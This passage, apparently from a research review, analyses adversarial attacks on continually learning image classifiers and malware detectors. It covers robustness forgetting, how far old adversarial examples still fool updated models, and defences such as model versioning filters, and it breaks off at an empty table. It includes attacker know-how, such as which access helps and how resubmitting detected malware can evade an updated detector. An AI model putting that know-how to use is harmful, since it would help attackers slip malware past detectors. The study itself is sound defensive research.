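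Adversarial training also reduces accuracy more in continual learning than in joint training. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12.5 points for the joint model and about 21 points for the replay learners (from 48.80% to 28.18% with the small buffer). Ordinary forgetting rose from 60.00 to 80.58 points with 200 stored images and from 15.35 to 37.72 points with 5,120.

### Robustness lost on images the model still recognises

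To separate a loss of robustness from ordinary forgetting, we need images that the model still classifies correctly but that an attacker can now push across a decision boundary.

The task-incremental results of Mi and colleagues show that there are many such images. In this setting, the model only has to choose between the two classes of the image's own stage. With adversarial training and 5,120 stored images, the continual learner ended with 91.24% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.59% under attack. The joint model scored 94.80% and 74.63% on the same two-way choices, so the continual learner was less than four points behind on unaltered images but 18 points behind under attack. Forgetting was 2.56 points for unaltered images and 19.34 for attacked ones.

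A small net drop in accuracy on earlier classes can hide many predictions that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse, but the published figures give a lower bound on how much robust accuracy was lost on images that the model still classified correctly when unaltered. The final model misclassified 8.76% of unaltered images across all five stages, so even if every error was on the first four stages, no more than 10.95% of those stages' images were wrong. Robust accuracy on the same stages had fallen by 19.34 points, so at least 8.4 points of the fall came from images that the model still classified correctly. With 200 stored images, the same calculation gives at least 17.5 points.

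In this setting, images from earlier classes cannot be misclassified as new classes, because the new classes are not possible outputs for those images. The loss of robustness must therefore come from changes in the shared features or in the earlier classes' weights.

In the class-incremental setting, the calculation can't rule out that ordinary errors caused the whole loss of robust accuracy on earlier stages. The learner with 5,120 stored images lost 41.66 points, but it could have misclassified up to 47.65% of those stages' unaltered images. The lower share of correctly classified images that resist attack suggests that ordinary errors don't explain the whole loss, but doesn't prove it.

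### Why adversarial training speeds up forgetting

Mi and colleagues attribute the extra forgetting to attacks on new images, which raise the probabilities of old classes and so make training push those classes' logits down more strongly.

The earlier three-class example, with C's weights at (0, 1), illustrates the size of the effect. Training on an unaltered image of class C with features (0, 1) pushed each old logit down with a strength of 0.21. If an attacker can move the features by up to 0.5, the perturbation that raises the loss most moves them to (0, 0.5), where the push is 0.27. With a trainable constant for each class, one step of size 1 on the perturbed image reduces the margin of the old input (1, 0) from 0.71 to 0.10, whereas the same step on the unaltered image reduces it to 0.19.

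Mi and colleagues found that, during training with 200 stored images, gradient norms were consistently larger for adversarial examples than for unaltered ones. The norm combines the push against old classes with the pull towards the correct one, so it does not isolate the cause of forgetting. Forgetting fell sharply when they adjusted the logits to weaken the push against old classes, which is better evidence that this push contributes to forgetting.

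Adversarial training on the stored images of old classes should help preserve robustness on those classes. But with a buffer of 200 images, the last stage begins with about 25 images for each of the eight old classes, compared with 5,000 for each new class.

The small buffer also causes a problem for adversarial training, which works only if the attacks it trains on resemble those the model will face later. Mi and colleagues argue that if the model has overfitted to a few stored images, its gradients at those images are biased, and it learns to resist the wrong perturbations. They call this gradient obfuscation. To test for it, they compared the gradients of continual and joint models, both adversarially trained. The average cosine similarity was below 0.4 and was higher with the larger buffer. The increase with buffer size is more informative than the low values themselves, because the gradients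 of two joint models with different random seeds would also differ to some extent.

Gradient obfuscation can make a model look robust only because attacks on it fail. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, lowered the robust accuracy of the two adversarially trained replay learners by less than a point, to 16.94% and 26.69%. The *Supplementary Materials* to the same paper contain a less reassuring result for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for unaltered and perturbed images. A learner trained this way with 200 stored images kept 15.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its defence success rate was only 7.55% against RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted classes. If the two figures are comparable, even AutoAttack overestimated that model's robustness.

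### Robust backward transfer

Cho and colleagues measure robustness forgetting with robust backward transfer (R-BWT). Let Rᵢⱼ be the accuracy on stage j's test images under 20-step PGD, after the model has trained on stage i. For T stages,

R-BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (R_Tₜ − Rₜₜ),

where the sum runs over the first T − 1 stages. Each term compares the final robust accuracy on a stage with the robust accuracy right after the model learned it. A negative value means a loss.

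Plain adversarial training on Split-CIFAR10, with no stored images, had an R-BWT of −72.36, meaning that robust accuracy on the first four stages was on average 72 points lower at the end than when the model had just learned them. Mi and colleagues, who measure the fall from the best earlier value, found a similar loss of 69.71 points in their version of this experiment.

At the end of training, the model classified 18.98% of unaltered images correctly and 16.30% under attack. A model that was always right on the last of five equal stages and always wrong on the others would score 20%. If the model got everything from the first four stages wrong, it must have scored 94.9% on the last stage's unaltered images and 81.5% under attack. On Split-CIFAR100, which has ten stages, a model that was right only on the last stage would score 10%, and the actual overall scores were 8.14% and 4.82%. Cho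 and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first stage's images throughout training on that dataset. For almost all the existing methods they tested, it fell to zero, with or without an attack, once the model had moved on to later stages.

The figure of −72.36 therefore comes from a model that no longer recognises its old classes at all. This is a real loss of robustness, but it shows no weakness that accuracy on unaltered images would have missed.

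Part of the loss would have occurred even with all the data available, because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. The joint model of Mi and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 74.63% when it chose between the two classes of a stage and 50.93% when it chose among all ten, a drop of about 24 points without any forgetting. A learner that has just finished a stage and ignores the old classes faces something close to the two-way choice, so R-BWT compares accuracy on an easier problem with accuracy on a harder one.

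Stored images reduced the loss, but less than one might expect. These are the results of Cho and colleagues for plain adversarial training on Split-CIFAR10:

| Stored images | Unaltered images correct (%) | Attacked images correct (%) | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.98 | 16.30 | −72.36 |
| 500 | 34.71 | 19.80 | −65.81 |
| 2,000 | 52.73 | 24.34 | −59.35 |

If the learner with 2,000 stored images did as well on the last stage as the learner with none, its average accuracy on the four earlier stages would be about 42% on unaltered images and 10% on attacked ones. The attack would fail on only about a quarter of the old images that the learner still recognised, compared with 86% of the new ones. The true figures for old images are probably somewhat higher, because replay tends to lower accuracy on the newest classes.

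An R-BWT close to zero can mean that the model never became robust and so had little robustness to lose. On Split-CIFAR100 without stored images, combining adversarial training with EWC improved R-BWT from −39.54 to −19.74, but final robust accuracy fell from 4.82% to 2.78%. Mi and colleagues found a similar pattern with X-DER, a replay method that shields old logits from new images. On Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images, its robustness forgetting was 27.84 points, compared with 69.58 for ordinary replay, but its final robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 16.82%.

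The simplest forms of distillation did no better. Cho and colleagues tried three that trained the new model on adversarial examples while preserving the old model's outputs for the old classes. Without stored images, their R-BWT ranged from −71.80 to −72.81, about the same as with no distillation. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. The attack on a new image often raises the logit of an old class. The new model must lower that logit to classify the image correctly, but distillation penalizes changes to it.

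The existing method LwF-MC avoids much of this conflict by giving each class its own yes-or-no loss and applying the new labels only to the new classes' outputs. When Cho and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 40.24%, more than double that of plain adversarial training, but robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 15.85% compared with 16.30%. LwF-MC matches the previous model's outputs only on unaltered images, so its distillation loss does not directly preserve that model's outputs on perturbed ones.

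### Loss of flatness

Cho and colleagues tested whether the flatness that adversarial training produces survives later stages. They measured changes in slope with gradient forgetting and changes in curvature with Hessian forgetting. For plain adversarial training, the scores were 1.641 and 2.184 on Split-CIFAR10, and 1.832 and 2.475 on Split-CIFAR100. They suggest that the loss of flatness is linked to the loss of robustness.

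The scores have no natural scale, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods, and the comparison gives mixed support. On Split-CIFAR10, EWC had higher scores than plain adversarial training (1.834 and 2.841) and much lower robust accuracy, at 8.47%. But LwF-MC had far lower scores (0.994 and 1.204), and its robust accuracy was no higher than that of plain adversarial training. These runs also used no stored images. When a model completely forgets a class, the slopes around that class's images also change, so high scores cannot show that lost flatness made the images vulnerable.

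There is a clearer argument for why slopes matter when the model still remembers the class. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, observed that later training easily erases the robustness that defences have built up. They start from an existing method that restricts weight updates so as to leave the outputs for old examples nearly unchanged. If X contains the inputs that a layer receives from old examples, one row per example, and ΔW is the change in the layer's weights, the condition is

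X ΔW = 0.

This protects accuracy on the old examples but lets the slopes around them change. Suppose that the lead of the correct class is w·x with w = (1, 0), and that the only old example is x = (1, 0). Its lead and margin are both 1. Adding (0, 2) to w satisfies the condition, because (1, 0)·(0, 2) = 0. The lead stays at 1, but the margin falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can now change the prediction.

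Ru and colleagues therefore add a condition on the derivatives of each layer's inputs with respect to the original image. If both conditions hold exactly at every layer, the outputs and their slopes at the old examples stay the same. They hypothesise that this preserves robustness if the defence had already made the slopes small. The conditions cannot guarantee robustness to every perturbation within an attacker's budget, because the slopes at a point only describe how the outputs change very close to it.

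### Pretrained models

All the experiments so far used small image datasets, and many of the networks were small too. Large pretrained models often forget less when they learn new tasks, so they might also keep more of their robustness.

Changing the architecture alone made little difference. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Mi and colleagues repeated their Split-CIFAR10 experiment with a vision transformer and 200 stored images. The transformer's robust accuracy was 18.05% and its robustness forgetting was 68.39 points, compared with 17.86% and 69.58 points for the original network. This experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

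Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, tested a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained small add-on weight matrices on six text tasks in sequence, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, without any remedy for forgetting. They scored classification by accuracy and writing by its overlap with a reference text. Average forgetting was 3.42 points on unaltered inputs but 8.78 points on perturbed ones:

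| Inputs | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.21 | 3.42 |
| Perturbed, average of five methods | 37.47 | 8.78 |

The problem persisted despite pretraining, with the loss under perturbation more than twice the ordinary loss. It was far smaller than the losses in the image experiments, but the tasks were also easier to keep apart. Each classification prompt listed the labels to choose from, so new classes did not compete with old ones. Most of the perturbations changed the numerical vectors that represent the words rather than the text itself, and one of the five methods chose its direction at random. Each task had 200 test examples, so the score for a single task is uncertain by several points.

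A study of robots found a much wider gap, though not with adversarial attacks. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, worked with Pi0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. It learned four sets of ten simulated tasks, one task at a time, with replay of 1,000 stored frames per task. After each task, the researchers tested it on the original scenes and on versions with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting, starting position or wording. The table gives the average fall in success rate since the model learned each task, in percentage points, with negative values for improvements:

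| Set of tasks | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

The model forgot almost nothing on the original scenes, but on the altered scenes its success on a task often fell to about zero after it had learned one or two more tasks. The stored frames all came from original scenes, and Ruiz and colleagues had suspected that replaying them would narrow what the model could handle.

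These results measure robustness to ordinary variation, not to an attacker, because nobody searched for the most damaging change to each scene. They also come from one model and one random seed. But they show that replay can preserve performance on the kind of data in the buffer while performance on variations of the same tasks disappears.

Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost the information it needed by training linear predictors to read the position of the robot's hand from the model's internal features. Predictors trained on original scenes failed on altered ones, but training them on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy. The information was still largely present, but in a form that predictors trained on the original scenes could not use.

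## Whether old adversarial examples work on updated models

Kim and Lee found that stage-transferred attacks, which use an earlier version of a model to attack the current one, often succeed even when the earlier version is nine updates old. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* reports that most attacks made using the first version lose their effectiveness within a few updates. However, Kim and Lee's attacks were untargeted, while the other study's were targeted.

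### Attacks that need only a wrong answer

Kim and Lee tested four class-incremental learners, all of which store old images. iCaRL combines replay with distillation, and ER-ACE and ER-AML apply different losses to new and stored images. GDumb trains a new network at every stage, using only the stored images. Kim and Lee trained each learner on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five stages of two, and on the usual ten-stage Split-CIFAR100.

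The researchers attacked the version from each stage with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, and then tested the resulting images on the final version. The budget was 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs. For an attack made on the version from stage a, the success rate against the final version T is

ASR(a→T) = (number of images in D₁:ₐ with f_T(x) = y and f_T(x′ₐ) ≠ y) / (number of images in D₁:ₐ with f_T(x) = y),

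where D₁:ₐ contains the test images of stages 1 to a, f_T(x) is the final version's prediction for image x, y is the correct class and x′ₐ is the image after the attack. If the final version correctly classifies 400 unaltered images from the first stage and 280 of them become wrong after the attack, the rate is 0.70. Images that the final version gets wrong without any attack do not count, so forgetting alone cannot raise the rate. A direct attack is the case a = T.

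These are some of the success rates on Split-CIFAR100:

| Learner | FGSM from stage 1 | FGSM, direct | AutoAttack from stage 1 | AutoAttack from stage 9 | AutoAttack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.697 | 0.836 | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.928 |
| GDumb | 0.701 | 0.802 | 0.110 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
| ER-ACE | 0.836 | 0.795 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.862 |
| ER-AML | 0.732 | 0.745 | 0.273 | 0.375 | 0.835 |

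With iCaRL, FGSM succeeded in 69.7% of cases when the attacker had only the first version of the model and in 83.6% when the attacker had the final version. (The paper's table lists these figures under iCaRL, but its text attributes them to GDumb.) PGD gave similar results.

Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that FGSM and PGD examples on CIFAR-10 largely kept working as the model learned more classes. The examples' success depended on how similar the new classes were to the old ones.

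### How much of this is transfer

The rates 0.697 and 0.836 are not directly comparable because they cover different images. The attack from stage 1 covers only the ten oldest classes, while the direct attack covers all 100. If later training has shortened the margins of the oldest classes, they will be easier to attack by any method. A direct attack on the same ten classes would show how much effectiveness an attacker loses by having an old copy, but Kim and Lee did not publish one. With ER-ACE, the attack from stage 1 succeeded more often than the direct attack, which suggests that the choice of images matters or that a single FGSM step uses the final version's gradients poorly.

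The FGSM results against GDumb are harder to explain. The attack's success rate was 0.713 with examples from stage 8, 0.972 with examples from stage 9, and 0.802 when applied directly. These three sets of images largely overlap, so the difference in classes can hardly account for such a jump.

AutoAttack is the strongest of the three methods when used directly, but its examples transferred much less well than FGSM's. A likely reason is that FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while AutoAttack returns the first example that fools the old model. That example may lie only just beyond the old boundary, so a small boundary shift can make it fail. AutoAttack's direct success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attacker with an old copy can fool the updated model.

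FGSM's high rates, by contrast, may overstate transfer. A continual learner with a small store of old images may classify many of them by a narrow margin, so a random change of the same size might also cause errors. A test with random perturbations would distinguish this fragility from transfer, but Kim and Lee report no such test.

The digit results make such a test seem especially useful. FGSM and PGD had the same success rates against iCaRL to three decimal places at every stage, from 0.774 at stage 1 to 0.953 for the direct attack. AutoAttack matched them at the first and last stages. How the attacker computed the perturbation seems to have made little difference.

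The other three learners were hardly vulnerable on Split-MNIST. FGSM examples from stage 1 succeeded 7.6% of the time against GDumb, 8.7% against ER-ACE and 2.0% against ER-AML, and direct attacks never exceeded 19%. These rates are surprisingly low for undefended networks, given that the direct FGSM attack by Goodfellow and colleagues caused errors on 89.4% of handwritten digits. Kim and Lee may have applied the budget of 0.3 to rescaled pixel values, which would make it a smaller change, but they do not say so. Their conclusion that continual learners are highly susceptible to transferred attacks therefore rests mainly on Split-CIFAR100 and, for the digits, on iCaRL alone.

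### Shared directions and steeper models

Kim and Lee attribute the transfer to two factors. Similar versions of a model share the directions in which a small change moves an image across a decision boundary. The loss of later versions also rises faster as the image changes, so a perturbation in a shared direction does more damage.

On Split-MNIST, the more similar an earlier version of a learner was to the final one, the closer the transferred attack's success rate came to that of the direct attack. Similarity was measured by the cosine similarity of the parameters and by CKA, which compares features. However, each learner had only four earlier versions. With each successive version, similarity rose and the attack also covered more classes, so the correlation cannot separate the two effects.

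Inherited weights cannot be the only reason that model versions stay similar enough for old adversarial examples to work. *GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, describes a learner that fills its memory with a balanced selection of images and trains a network from scratch only on those images. Its successive versions share an architecture and some stored images, but none starts from another's trained weights. FGSM examples from stage 1 still succeeded against GDumb in 70.1% of cases on Split-CIFAR100, about as often as against iCaRL.

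The AutoAttack results do not settle whether inherited weights help old adversarial examples transfer to updated models. Examples from stage 1 transferred least well to GDumb, which does not continue from earlier weights, with a success rate of 0.110. That is consistent with inherited weights helping. But examples from stage 3 had a success rate of 0.496 against GDumb, compared with 0.364 for ER-ACE and 0.314 for ER-AML, which both continue from earlier weights.

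The evidence for the second part is the asymmetry of transfer between earlier and later versions, which similarity alone cannot explain. Kim and Lee measured it with PGD on the last two versions of each Split-MNIST learner:

| Learner | Made on stage 4, tested on stage 5 | Made on stage 5, tested on stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.941 | 0.843 |
| GDumb | 0.109 | 0.047 |
| ER-ACE | 0.118 | 0.108 |
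| ER-AML | 0.127 | 0.094 |

All four learners were more vulnerable to attacks from the earlier version, though ER-ACE by only one point. Two measures of steepness and curvature also rose from stage to stage, which is consistent with the explanation.

New classes could produce the same asymmetry without any change in steepness. The stage 5 version has classes for two digits that the stage 4 version lacks. An attack on the later version may push an image towards one of those digits, which the earlier version cannot output. In the three-class example, the shortest attack on the last version leads towards the new class C and causes no error in the version with only A and B. An attack that moves the input from A to B causes an error in every version. Restricting the attack on the later version to the eight shared digits would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

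Kim and Lee also tested three methods that adapt adversarial training to continual learning: TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+. All three lowered the success rates on Split-CIFAR100, but FGSM examples from stage 9 still succeeded nearly 50% of the time. Direct attacks can do similar damage to adversarially trained continual learners. In the Split-CIFAR10 experiment by Mi and colleagues, the learner with 5,120 stored images lost about 56% of its correct answers under direct PGD. The defended models may therefore be vulnerable to old attacks more because they are not robust in general than because they are especially weak against transferred examples.

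### Attacks that need a particular wrong answer

The attacker in *Improving Sustainability* has a harder task. With access to only the first version of the model, which covers ten classes, the attacker chooses one of those classes as the target and tries to find a single perturbation that makes every later version assign any image to it. The attacker knows the names of all the classes the model will learn but has none of its training data.

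The study covered nine learners on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, each in ten stages of ten classes. The budget was 32/255. The main score is the average success over all versions,

(1/(M·C)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[fᵢ(xⱼ + δ) = y_t],

where M is the number of versions, C the number of test images, δ the perturbation and y_t the target class.

Most existing attacks worked poorly on updated models. In one CIFAR-100 test, the success rate of a typical attack designed to imitate the target class stayed above 20% for no more than 30 newly learned classes. The paper's explanation is that each update moves the regions of the old classes, so the perturbation no longer pushes the image towards the target. Instead, it either pushes the image into a different wrong class or has no effect.

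Updates cannot explain some of the low average success rates, because those attacks were already weak on the first version. The attacker has that version and it counts toward the average, so an attack that always worked on it and never again would average 10% over ten versions. CGNC, an older attack, averaged only 0.17% on CIFAR-100, so its success rate on the first version was at most 1.7%. For two other older attacks, GAKer and CleanSheet, the maximums are about 6% and 35%.

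The results for MIFGSM, an iterative form of FGSM that depends on the first version's gradients, are better evidence that old adversarial examples become less effective after updates. The attack averaged 21.64% across all ten model versions on CIFAR-100, so its average on the nine later versions must have been between 13% and 24%, depending on how well it did on the first.

The paper proposes an attack, called SAE, that depends less on the model's first version. SAE also uses a public model trained on images and text to get a more general representation of the target class, and it filters out example images that already resemble the target. Its average success rate was 50.07% on CIFAR-100 and 29.71% on ImageNet-100, compared with 32.49% and 20.84% for the best older attacks. These gains are much smaller than the paper's headline figure of 31.28 points, which compares SAE with the average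 of all the older attacks, including those that hardly worked.

SAE's average success rate over both datasets falls from about 40% to 35.45% when the first version is excluded. This implies a success rate of about 80% on the first version and less than half that, on average, on later ones, even though SAE was designed to keep working after updates.

The results also depended heavily on the target class. Across five learners on CIFAR-100, average success ranged from 18.22% for "cloud" to 87.20% for "bicycle". For "skyscraper", halving the budget to 16/255 reduced average success from 77.37% to 54.15%. Adversarial training reduced SAE's success on the same target from 70.97% to 41.26% with the learner iCaRL and from 62.35% to 51.26% with the learner Foster.

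### Why both findings can be true

After an update, an old perturbation may still cause an error but no longer produce the class the attacker wanted. Suppose a model has only two classes, A with weights (1, 0) and B with weights (−1, 0). An attacker moves an input of class A from (1, 0) to (−0.2, 0), where A's logit is −0.2 and B's is 0.2, so the model predicts B. An update then adds class C with weights (−2, 0) and changes nothing else. At the perturbed input, C's logit is 0.4, so the model now predicts C. The unaltered input still belongs to A. The old attack therefore still works by Kim and Lee's definition, but it has failed if the attacker wanted the model to predict B.

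*Improving Sustainability* is consistent with this account. A footnote excludes untargeted attacks because a large enough perturbation can still mislead the updated models. iCaRL is the only learner that both studies tested on CIFAR-100, and both divided the training into the same stages. FGSM examples from the first version caused errors in the final version 69.7% of the time, while the targeted attacks MIFGSM and SAE had average success rates of 17.94% and 36.49% over all versions. The targeted attacks had a much larger perturbation budget, so the budget cannot explain their lower success.

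Other differences between the studies probably matter too. Kim and Lee computed a separate perturbation for each image, whereas the targeted study needed one that worked for all images. Kim and Lee also left out images that the final version already misclassified. Neither study measured both targeted errors and errors of any kind on the same perturbed images, which would show directly how many missed the target but still caused an error.

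Targeted attacks can still work after a model is replaced if the classes stay the same. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, trained several versions of each of four image classifiers from scratch, with the same architecture and main training data but different additional images. Targeted attacks succeeded on average 97.2% of the time against the versions they were made on and 86.6% against the next one. The attacker's need to produce a particular class therefore cannot by itself explain why targeted attacks become less effective in class-incremental learning. The decline seems to depend on what the update does to that class, through new competing classes, feature drift or forgetting.

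### Stable learners preserve old attacks

Methods that limit forgetting are designed to keep the model's outputs from changing, so they can preserve wrong outputs as well as correct ones. According to the bound by Li and colleagues, if one class leads another by enough, a small update won't reverse their order. This also applies when a wrong class leads the correct one on a perturbed image. A new class may overtake both, but the answer will still be wrong.

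The comparison of learners in *Improving Sustainability* fits this argument at its two extremes. These are SAE's average success rates, with the learners' average accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, all in per cent:

| Learner | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | SAE success, CIFAR-100 | SAE success, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.23 | 9.38 | 6.04 |
| iCaRL | 62.85 | 36.49 | 21.74 |
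| Replay | 58.38 | 37.56 | 18.92 |
| MEMO | 71.69 | 52.72 | 32.88 |
| WA | 65.54 | 63.51 | 24.09 |
| PodNet | 55.65 | 85.30 | 83.89 |

The attack lasted longest on PodNet, a distillation method that also keeps the outputs of the network's intermediate layers close to their earlier values. It faded fastest under plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting. SAE would average 9.38% if it succeeded on 94% of images on the first version and on none after that.

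Fine-tuning offers no useful protection, though, because a model that has forgotten the target class rarely predicts it for any image, perturbed or not. The same forgetting that stops the attack also gives ordinary users wrong answers. The attack does not consistently last longer on more accurate learners. PodNet was less accurate on CIFAR-100 than every other learner in the table except fine-tuning, and MEMO, the most accurate, ranked in the middle for attack success. PodNet's stability could plausibly explain its attack results, but the study did not vary stability on its own. A tendency to favour old classes could also help an attack that targets one of them.

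Goswami and colleagues altered new images to stand in for old classes, relying on such attacks still working after the model was updated. They call this continual adversarial transferability. Images closer to an old class's centre in the old model also tended to be closer to its true centre in the updated one, and this held for the altered images too. Goswami and colleagues attribute this to distillation, which keeps the two models similar. Using the altered images to correct the stored class centres raised final accuracy on ten-stage CIFAR-100 from 41.31% to 46.48%, so the altered images must have moved with the old classes closely enough to be useful.

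This suggests that an attack can still work after the boundaries move, as long as the perturbed image and the target class move together. However, the experiment measured distances between features, not whether an attacker limited to small changes would succeed.

### Making versions different on purpose

If similar versions of a model share weaknesses, an owner whose model has leaked could train a replacement to have different weaknesses. Retraining with a new random seed is unlikely to be enough, because networks trained on the same data tend to make similar errors under attack.

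Shan and colleagues' system, Neo, adds synthetic images unrelated to the task to each class's training set and changes these images from version to version. As the 86.6% transfer rate shows, this alone does little to stop old attacks. Neo therefore adds a filter that exploits the fact that an adversarial example usually fits the leaked version better than the new one. For an input x that the new version assigns to class y, the filter computes

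Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)],

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of y and j runs over the leaked versions. Suppose an old attack gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 in the leaked version but only 0.60 in the new one. The losses are 0.01 and 0.51, so Δ is 0.50. For an ordinary image with a probability of 0.95 in both versions, Δ is zero. The filter rejects inputs above a threshold, which the owner sets from ordinary images to obtain an acceptable rate of false alarms.

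With the filter, the system could recover from 7–10 successive leaks before attacks built on all the leaked versions succeeded more than 20% of the time. Attacks designed to evade the filter typically reduced the number of recoverable leaks by less than one.

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tried to reduce the transfer itself. In their theoretical analysis of linear classifiers, transfer from one version to the next is the share of the first version's error region that also lies in the second's:

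transfer(1→2) = area(E₁ ∩ E₂) / area(E₁),

where E₁ and E₂ are the regions of inputs that each version wrongly assigns to the attacker's target class. If the regions do not overlap, no targeted attack on the first version works on the second. The second version still has an error region of its own, so an attacker who obtains it can start again.

For deep networks, Ding and colleagues chose the additional training images more carefully. They trained 50 candidate versions and picked as each replacement the one that best resisted attacks built on all the previous versions. Targeted attacks built on a single earlier version succeeded on average 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on images of skin lesions and 2% on faces. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 91.4%, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary model.

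An attacker who had collected every earlier version did much better, succeeding 75.2% of the time against the eighth CIFAR-10 version. When Ding and colleagues added Neo's filter, the success rate fell to 22.5%. They did not test the method on ImageNet because training a large pool of candidates takes a lot of computation, and they note that stronger attacks might do better.

Neither system transfers easily to continual learning. Both train every version from scratch on the full original dataset, which a continual learner no longer has, and both are designed to create differences between versions, which distillation would suppress. The filter also relies on ordinary images having nearly the same loss in every version. After an update adds classes, the new version may give an old class a probability of 0.60 on a genuine image of that class, where the old version gave 0.95. The image's Δ would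 be 0.46, almost the same as for the attack in the example above.

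## Whether an update gives an attacker something new

An attack that worked on the old version and still works on the new one exploits a weakness that the update did not create. The claim that an update gives an attacker something new depends on four premises:

1. The update changes the model's predictions for some inputs.
2. Some of those inputs lie within the perturbation budget of a real example that was safe before.
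3. An attacker with realistic access can find them.
4. The attack would have failed on the old version.

"Safe" and "failed" each have a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the old version correctly classified one particular altered image that fools the new version, so that image lies in a gap. In the strong sense, no attack within the budget worked on the old version, so the example is a robustness negative flip. A gap gives an attacker little that is new if they could already fool the old version with a different perturbation of the same example.

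### Changed predictions near real examples

The first premise is easy to establish, and the changes also affect newer data. Ghiani and colleagues tested their malware detectors on apps from the current and later stages. On ELSA, the average negative flip rate on this malware was 3.08% after training on new apps only and 1.46% after training on all apps so far. An update can therefore make a detector miss malware that the old version recognised, even though the old version had not trained on apps from the same months.

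These changes matter more when they are close to inputs an attacker might submit, and *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) found that they can be very close. The paper compared image classifiers with versions compressed to run on phones and cameras. Storing one network's weights with fewer bits changed the prediction from right to wrong on 1,510 of about 30,000 test images (5%), and from wrong to right on 925. A search for small perturbations that would fool the compressed version but not the original succeeded on 92–97% of images for three networks compressed in this way, and on 98–100% when the compression removed weights instead. In these networks, almost every image was close to a region where the two versions disagreed, although compression had changed the predictions for few unaltered images.

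Those networks had no defence against adversarial examples, so the results support the second premise only in the weak sense. Angioni and colleagues provide the evidence for the strong sense. They found robustness negative flips on roughly 2–6% of images when a more robust model replaced a less robust one.

Updates also remove vulnerabilities. In one of those replacements, the new model's robust accuracy was only 0.25 points higher than the old one's. The attack began to work on 5.45% of the test images and, by the accounting identity, stopped working on 5.70%. About 35% of the images were vulnerable in both versions, so an attacker who could use any image gained nothing from the update. It did help an attacker who needed to alter one particular image, if that image was among the 5.45%.

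### What the attacker needs to know

A gap is a difference between two versions, so deliberately searching for one requires information about both. Hao and colleagues found that attackers succeeded most often with full access to the original and compressed models. With only the compressed model, an attacker could train an imitation of the original and still find gaps on 71–96% of images. Without the parameters of either model, the success rate was 30–77%. With full access, the attack designed to fool only the compressed model was at most 3.6% worse at fooling it than ordinary PGD, which ignores the original.

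In continual learning, the attacker may instead have a copy of an old release but no access to the current one. The attacker can then use the old version to search for inputs that it gets wrong. If an input found this way also fools the new version, the new version has usually inherited the weakness. The high transfer rates that Kim and Lee measured are therefore evidence that old copies are useful to attackers, but not that updates create vulnerabilities. Kim and Lee counted an example as a success even if it had not fooled the version it was made on, so their rate may include some gaps (examples that fool only the new version), but they did not count these separately.

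An attacker with no access to any version of the model can resubmit inputs that failed before the update. Any that now succeed do so because the model changed. This is a realistic concern for malware, which needs no perturbation to do harm if the detector misses it. On ELSA, nearly 4% of previously detected malware escaped detection after an average update on new apps alone. If an attacker had 20 detected apps and each escaped independently, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 54%, compared with about 24% for a detector trained on all the apps so far. Related apps probably escape together, which would lower both figures, and signatures can still catch exact copies.

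*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compares attacks that use full access to the detector with attacks that use queries. The detector converts Windows programs into images and adapts to drift, the gradual change in malware, by learning features that are similar in older and newer samples. The researchers trained five monthly versions, each on the same malware from spring 2024 plus 500 labelled files from that version's month, then attacked each version with malware from the following month.

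An attacker with full access to the undefended detector evaded it every time in all five months, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255. An attacker who could see only the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time on average, using changes that left the programs working. This comparison exaggerates the value of full access, because PGD altered the images that the detector makes from the files, and an altered image may not correspond to a working program. The success of the query attack also depends on the detector, since the same attack evaded a different one more than 90% of the time.

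Adversarial training against PGD reduced that attack's success to 3.2%, and separate training against the query attack reduced its success to 5.1%. Training against the query attack gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD did not reliably help against the query attack. One defence lowered the query attack's success further, to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware fell from 70.3% to 31.3%.

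The study supports the third premise but does not test the fourth, because Li and colleagues did not compare how successive versions responded to the same files. That comparison would add little for PGD, since every undefended version already failed on every file tested and had no robustness for an update to remove. But the query attack failed on most files, so an update could have made some of them newly vulnerable.

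The table compares what each kind of access gives an attacker. The success rates come from different systems and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attackers.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can find | Example of measured success |
|---|---|---|
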